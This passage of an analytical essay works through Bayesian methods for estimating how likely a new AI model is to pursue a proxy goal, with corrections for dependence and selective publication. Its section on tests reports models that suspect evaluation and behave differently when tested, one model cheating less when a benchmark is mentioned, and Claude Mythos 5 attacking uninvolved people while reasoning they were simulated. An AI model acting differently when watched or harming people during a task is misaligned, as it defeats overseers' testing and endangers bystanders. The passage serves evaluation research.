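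The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (0 or 1), shows the size of the improvement more clearly. The forecaster scored 0.134, where lower is better. About 22 per cent of the test combinations showed an increase, so forecasting 22 per cent every time would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.172. The gain is real but moderate. The 426 test combinations involve only five models, so they are far from 426 independent trials. All 17 models in the study were language models, so it does not show whether results from mazes would help.

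### From tests to real work

Even if the managers find a closely matching class of past systems, its rate may still not predict how the model will behave at work, because most known rates come from tests.

The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

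Let w be the share of test runs in which a model considers this possibility, e its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and u its rate in the others. The rate that testers observe is

we + (1 − w)u

Suppose the observed rate is 2 per cent. If the model suspects a test in 10 per cent of runs, the rate in the other runs can't be higher than about 2.2 per cent. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, the rate in the others could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent, because there are so few of them. A low overall rate is then weak evidence about ordinary work, unless the testers also know that suspicion makes little difference to what the model does.

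A model may consider that it is in a test without changing what it does, so the 96 per cent doesn't measure distorted results. Anthropic's own measure comes closer, using readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. By this measure, it did so in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models, as cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

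Tests may make a model look better or worse than it is. Fable 5.2 cheated less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, which suggests that tests can make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models studied did worse in safety tests than on similar decisions in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for.

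They also found that telling a model it was in a test had no significant effect on its success rate, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the rate in opposite directions. This may explain why Fable 5.2 reacted so strongly to the added sentence, which told it that the benchmark measured agent behaviour.

A model's belief that nothing is real can also serve as an excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi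 and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for deciding whether a model can behave badly, but how often it does so in a test doesn't show how often it would at work.

### Forecasts made in advance

Someone who thinks the rate at which past systems pursued the intended goal will hold for a new system can test this by writing down a forecast before the result is known. Once the result is known, it is too easy to pick whichever past systems happened to match it.

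Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in real conversations. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. An automatic grader counted misbehaviour in the replies, and they used the resulting rates as their forecasts. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but used a method they had changed after GPT-5.4's release.

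This approach largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When asked to classify transcripts of its own work, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from each set of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

The forecasts were informative but uneven. The simulation was compared with a rival method based on prompts that had caused trouble before, with each kind of misbehaviour in each release counted as one case. In 13 cases, both methods made a forecast and the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them and the rival in 7. Over three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common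 than others and a forecaster could score well just by knowing which ones.

The researchers' forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, and estimate that with a perfect simulation their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

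These forecasts test whether a rate carries over from simulation to real use. To test whether it carries over from old systems to new ones, the company's managers would need a forecast from each reference class before anyone examined the new model. Suppose the forecast based on game agents is a 70 per cent chance that the new model pursues a proxy goal, and the forecast based on the previous model is 10 per cent. If the new model pursues the intended goal, the two forecasts gave that result probabilities of 30 and 90 per cent, so the evidence favours the previous model as the better predictor by 3 to 1. Three independent models with the same outcome would favour it by 27 to 1. A single model that learned the proxy would favour the game agents by 7 to 1.

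*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing a reference class, although statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. An evaluator that forecast the behaviour of hundreds of models could check whether forecasts of 20 per cent came true about 20 per cent of the time among coding agents, among each developer's models and in other overlapping groups. A company with one model would have too few forecasts to learn much from this check.

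Forecasters would need to fix the intended goal and the tests in advance, and to include models whose training differed sharply from their predecessors'. When developers change little between releases, the rate at which the previous model pursued the intended goal will look like an excellent guide to the next model's rate, but this is little evidence that it will predict well when a developer tries something new.

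## Estimating a prior from a few unlike cases

The company's managers may have only a few past systems to predict from, which differ from one another and from the planned model. They still need a probability, and to get one they have to make assumptions about what was plausible before they saw the cases, how independent the cases are and how the cases came to be published.

The four set-ups that Langosco and colleagues built are a simple example. The agents pursued a proxy in all four (CoinRun, the cheese maze, the yellow-line maze, and Keys and Chests), if we grant that the designers of the yellow-line maze wanted the agent to seek lines.

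### Four proxies out of four

The observed rate is 100 per cent, and the usual formula for its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero. Taken literally, this means every future set-up will produce a proxy. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against such formulas for small samples. The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, even with 100 test questions.

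One of the alternatives they recommend is Bayesian and starts with a distribution over θ, the unknown share of set-ups that produce an agent pursuing a proxy. Statisticians also call this distribution a prior, but it describes the rate across set-ups, whereas the managers want a prior for one new agent. Under a uniform prior, every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

If the set-ups are independent, the probability of four proxies is θ⁴. Multiplying the uniform prior by θ⁴, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives

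posterior density = 5θ⁴

This is the Beta(5, 1) distribution. More generally, after s cases of a proxy and f cases of the intended goal, a uniform prior becomes Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), whose mean is (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). Here the mean is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is also the probability that an agent from a fifth set-up of the same kind pursues a proxy. The probability that θ is below x is x⁵, so the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.025^(1/5) to 0.975^(1/5), or about 0.48 to 0.995.

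A different prior gives a different estimate. A tutorial for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, explains that we can read a Beta(a, b) prior as a record of a − 1 earlier cases of one outcome and b − 1 of the other. Suppose a sceptic starts with Beta(2, 8), as if one earlier set-up had produced a proxy and seven had not. The four new cases raise the sceptic's estimate from 20 to 43 per cent. Someone who starts with the reverse, Beta(8, 2), goes from 80 to 86 per cent. The two estimates are now closer, but the second is still twice the first.

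Whether a prior is uniform depends on the scale, so the uniform prior isn't a neutral choice between them. A prior that is flat in θ is not flat in the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). A prior flat in the log-odds would be useless here, because after four cases of an agent pursuing a proxy and none of an agent pursuing the intended goal, it would put practically all its weight on a proxy rate of 100 per cent.

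### Why four cases may count as fewer

The calculation treats the four set-ups as independent, but they have a lot in common. The same team built them all from the same collection of games, and three of the four are mazes. The agents all learned with the same algorithm and used the same network design, a version of IMPALA with its memory removed. If something about that network or algorithm favours proxies, it could have produced all four results.

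The earlier formula for clustered samples can correct for this if we treat the four set-ups as one cluster, with ρ as the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, the four count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent cases. Using 1.6 proxies instead of 4 gives Beta(2.6, 1), with a mean of 0.72 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 0.99.

Using a fractional number of cases is a shortcut, but we can check it against a simple model. Suppose there is a probability ρ that a single shared cause settled all four outcomes, and otherwise they were independent. The probability of four proxies is then ρθ + (1 − ρ)θ⁴. With ρ at 0.5 and a uniform prior, the posterior mean is

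(0.5/3 + 0.5/6) / (0.5/2 + 0.5/5) = 0.71

which is close to the shortcut's 0.72.

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for training set-ups, but medical researchers have measured it for patients who share a clinic. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated it for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 practices in and around Vermont. The median was 0.0185, which would make four cases count as 3.8 independent ones. The highest value, 0.288, would make them count as 2.1, and was for whether patients were up to date with a blood test that their practice orders. Characteristics of the patients themselves, such as whether they had arthritis, mostly varied little between practices. The 2022 results depend heavily on choices the team made for every agent, so a high value seems more plausible than one near the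 median.

Similar experiments add little evidence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents pursued proxies in three more tasks when training never separated the proxy from the intended goal, but they modelled these tasks on the earlier ones and used the same algorithm and a similar network. If ρ is still 0.5, the seven cases count as 1.75 independent cases, up from 1.6 for the first four. The total stays below 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many similar cases are added.

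### Correcting for selective publication

Researchers may also have been more likely to publish these cases because the agents pursued proxies. Let k be how many times likelier they are to publish a proxy than an intended goal. By the earlier selection formula, the share of proxies among published cases is

w = kθ / (1 + (k − 1)θ)

The probability that four independent published cases are all proxies is therefore w⁴ rather than θ⁴. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is

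∫ θw⁴ dθ / ∫ w⁴ dθ

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If k is 1, then w equals θ and the result is (1/6)/(1/5), the same 0.83 as before.

Now let k be 25. Substituting u = 1 + 24θ turns w into (25/24)(1 − 1/u), and u runs from 1 to 25. Most of the constants cancel, which leaves

(1/24) × ∫ (u − 1)(1 − 1/u)⁴ du / ∫ (1 − 1/u)⁴ du

We can expand the fourth power and integrate term by term. The integral in the numerator is about 216.75 and the one in the denominator about 15.22, so the mean is 216.75/(24 × 15.22), or 0.59. The 95 per cent interval widens to between 0.12 and 0.98.

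If researchers never publish cases where the agent pursued the intended goal, k is infinite and w is 1 for every θ above zero. All four published cases are then certain to involve proxies whatever the true rate, so they are no evidence about that rate. The posterior equals the prior, with a mean of 0.50.

The next table combines both corrections. For the last column, the exponent on w is 1.6 instead of 4.

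| How much likelier researchers are to publish a proxy (k) | Posterior mean, four independent cases | Posterior mean, cases worth 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 25 times | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 100 times | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Intended goals never published | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Fairly moderate assumptions remove much of the apparent evidence. With no corrections, the probability that more than half of set-ups produce a proxy is 97 per cent. With k at 25 and the cases worth 1.6, it is 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent before considering the cases.

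All these values of k are guesses. For economics research, Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, propose two ways to estimate the equivalent number, one using systematic replications and the other using collections of studies of the same question. They apply these methods to experiments in economics and psychology and to research on minimum wages and de-worming programmes.

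Replication would probably reveal less about proxy goals than it does about effects in psychology. When a published psychological effect owes a lot to luck, repeating the experiment tends to give a smaller one. A second team that retrained the CoinRun agent would expect to find the same proxy, even if many games with well-behaved agents had gone unpublished. To estimate k, researchers would need to know about those unpublished set-ups.

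### A separate rate for each set-up

So far we have counted each set-up as either a proxy or a success. But agents from the same set-up can differ, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in their simplified maze. We need a way to use multiple runs from one set-up without counting each run as a new set-up.

Statisticians use a hierarchical model to estimate a prior from a few unlike cases. The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* introduces the idea with hospitals. Each hospital has its own survival rate for cardiac patients, but it is reasonable to expect the rates to be related, so data from one hospital should influence the estimates for the others.

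Stan's tutorial takes 18 baseball players' first 45 attempts to hit the ball in the 1970 season and predicts their success rates for the rest of it. Treating all the players as equally good gives each a rate of 27 per cent, which ignores real differences in skill, while treating them as unrelated relies too heavily on each player's short record. Roberto Clemente's success rate fell from 40 per cent in the first 45 attempts to 35 per cent in the remainder, and Max Alvis's rose from 16 to 20 per cent. Both moved towards the average, as a hierarchical model would have predicted.

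For training set-ups, the model has three levels:

φ ~ Uniform(0, 1)

θ_j ~ Beta(κφ, κ(1 − φ))

y_j ~ Binomial(n_j, θ_j)

The common rate φ is the average across the population of set-ups. Set-up j has its own rate θ_j, and y_j of its n_j runs produce a proxy. κ controls how much set-ups differ. If κ is large, every θ_j is close to φ, and if it is small, most are near 0 or 1, as Shah and colleagues expect. The correlation ρ between two runs of the same set-up is 1/(κ + 1), so ρ = 0.5 corresponds to κ = 1.

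Suppose κ is 1, the common rate is about 50 per cent and researchers have trained one agent in each of four independent set-ups. They have enough budget left to train either 100 more agents in one of the mazes or one agent in each of 100 new set-ups.

| Agents trained | Standard error of the common rate |
|---|---|
| One in each of 4 set-ups | 25 points |
| The same, plus 100 more in one maze | 22 points |
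| The same, plus one in each of 100 new set-ups | 5 points |

The 100 extra agents reduce the standard error of the maze's own rate to at most 5 points, but the maze is still one draw from the population of set-ups. By the formula for effective sample size, its 101 runs are equivalent to 101/(1 + 100 × 0.5), or 1.98, independent observations of the common rate, compared with 1 for the first run alone. Another thousand runs would leave the total below 2.

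Extra seeds also help estimate κ, which requires several runs in each of several set-ups. One run per set-up provides no information about κ, because a single run produces a proxy goal with probability φ whatever κ is. Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour was consistent across seeds in each of their experiments, which suggests that κ is small, but four similar set-ups aren't enough to establish that.

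Until there are better data, the prior on κ will strongly influence the result. Stan's tutorial restricts κ to values above 1, a cautious choice for baseball players, whose abilities are fairly similar. For training set-ups, the same restriction would rule out any ρ above 0.5 before the analysis began. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior for the same quantity that puts 63 per cent of its weight below 1. They designed it for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Among the methods they compared, only this clustered Bayesian model gave accurate intervals at every sample size. But their main simulations drew the true values from the same priors that the analysis assumed, so this result doesn't show which prior suits trained agents.

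The model can have further levels. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models, intended partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The paper suggests grouping language models by developer, for example, since models from one developer may perform similarly. A level for research teams could replace the guessed correlation between the four game set-ups with an estimate, but only if more teams had run experiments.

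### Using what is known about the training

The managers know things about their planned training that could narrow the estimate. For instance, they may know whether it will include situations where passing the tests and serving customers require different code.

All four 2022 set-ups had training that barely separated the goals, if at all. In the earlier formula for the overall rate, qp + (1 − q)r, such cases are evidence about p, the chance of a proxy when training fails to separate the goals. They don't bear on q, the share of set-ups where this happens, or on r, the chance of a proxy in the rest. If the managers begin with independent uniform priors for all three, the four proxies raise the mean of p to 0.83 and leave the other two at 0.50. The overall estimate is then

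0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.67

before any correction for dependence or publication. The earlier figure of 0.83 assumed in effect that every future set-up would be as ambiguous as these four.

The managers can make a better estimate if they know roughly what share of training situations will distinguish the goals. The next table groups results from ordinary training by that share. It combines the four original set-ups, the CoinRun agents that trained with 2 per cent of coins placed at random, and the three tasks of Abdel Sadek and colleagues at shares of zero, 1 and 10 per cent. Each estimate starts from a uniform prior.

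| Share of distinguishing situations in training | Proxies | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| None or almost none | 7 of 7 | 89% |
| 1 to 2 per cent | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| About 10 per cent | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| All results together | 9 of 14 | 62.5% |

The overall figure of 62.5 per cent is a poor guide for a company that knows which row its training belongs in. It also depends on which shares the researchers tried. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents at shares below 1 per cent, and those agents usually pursued a proxy. Adding three such shares for each task, and scoring all nine results as proxies, would raise the overall figure to 76 per cent but leave the estimates for the three rows unchanged.

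These estimates are rough because the same few tasks appear in more than one row, and each row has so few results that the uniform prior accounts for much of the estimate. The 20 per cent in the third row, for example, comes from three successes and no proxies.

With more data, researchers could replace the rows with a logistic regression, which Luettgau and colleagues use as their basic model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

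Here p is the chance that the agent pursues a proxy, x₁ could be the share of distinguishing situations, and x₂ could indicate whether training was ordinary or regret-based. The β terms measure how much each feature matters. The model can combine several features without a separate row for every combination. It can also be hierarchical, with a separate starting level for each task.

The regression adds an assumption about the shape of the relationship. A straight line in log-odds through the first and third rows predicts a proxy rate of about 83 per cent when 1.5 per cent of situations distinguish the goals, but the table gives 50 per cent. The true effect may be steeper at small shares, or the four results in the middle row may be misleading. Fourteen results from two closely related sets of experiments aren't enough to tell which.

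### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

A critic could accept every step above and still object to giving the managers a number, because "59 per cent" looks like a measurement but depends on an invented value of k and a prior that nobody has to accept. The 95 per cent interval of 0.12 to 0.98 doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it assumes that the prior and k are correct and that the cases are independent. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism, that the choice of an informative prior can be arbitrary and bias the result. They use uniform priors so that the data determine their error bars, but with only four cases, as here, even a uniform prior lowers the estimate from 100 per cent to 83.

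*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for AI evaluation, raises the question of whether people would ignore uncertainty when making decisions even if the statistics were well calibrated. If so, the managers may remember the 59 per cent but forget the interval and the assumptions behind it.

The usual reply is that refusing to state a prior doesn't remove it. If the managers approve the training run without extra tests, they are acting as though a proxy were fairly unlikely, and if they cancel it, as though one were likely. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about the conventional method of maximum likelihood, which picks the rate that makes the data most probable. It seems to need no prior, but they say it relies on a hidden uniform one. For the four set-ups, maximum likelihood gives a rate of 100 per cent. *How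 to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* also concludes that having no measure of uncertainty is riskier than using methods that statisticians still argue about.

The reply is right that the managers can't avoid an assumption, but that doesn't justify giving them a single figure. With the whole table of posterior means, they can see that the answer falls from 0.83 to about 0.5 as k increases, and that k matters more than whether the cases count as 4 or 1.6. They can then ask whether any value in that range would change their decision. Suppose they would pay for extra tests if the chance of a proxy were above 25 per cent. Every entry in the table is above that, so they needn't agree on k. If their limit were 65 per cent, the decision would depend on k, which nobody has measured, and they would have good reason to look for better evidence before relying on the estimate.

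Stating the priors also shows how much evidence it would take to bring people's estimates closer together. Suppose researchers picked ten set-ups at random from the population the managers care about, trained one agent in each and published every result, and three agents pursued a proxy. Leaving the 2022 cases aside, the sceptic who began at 20 per cent would move to 25 per cent, and the person who began at 80 per cent would move to 55 per cent. With 100 set-ups and 30 proxies, their estimates would be 29 and 35 per cent.
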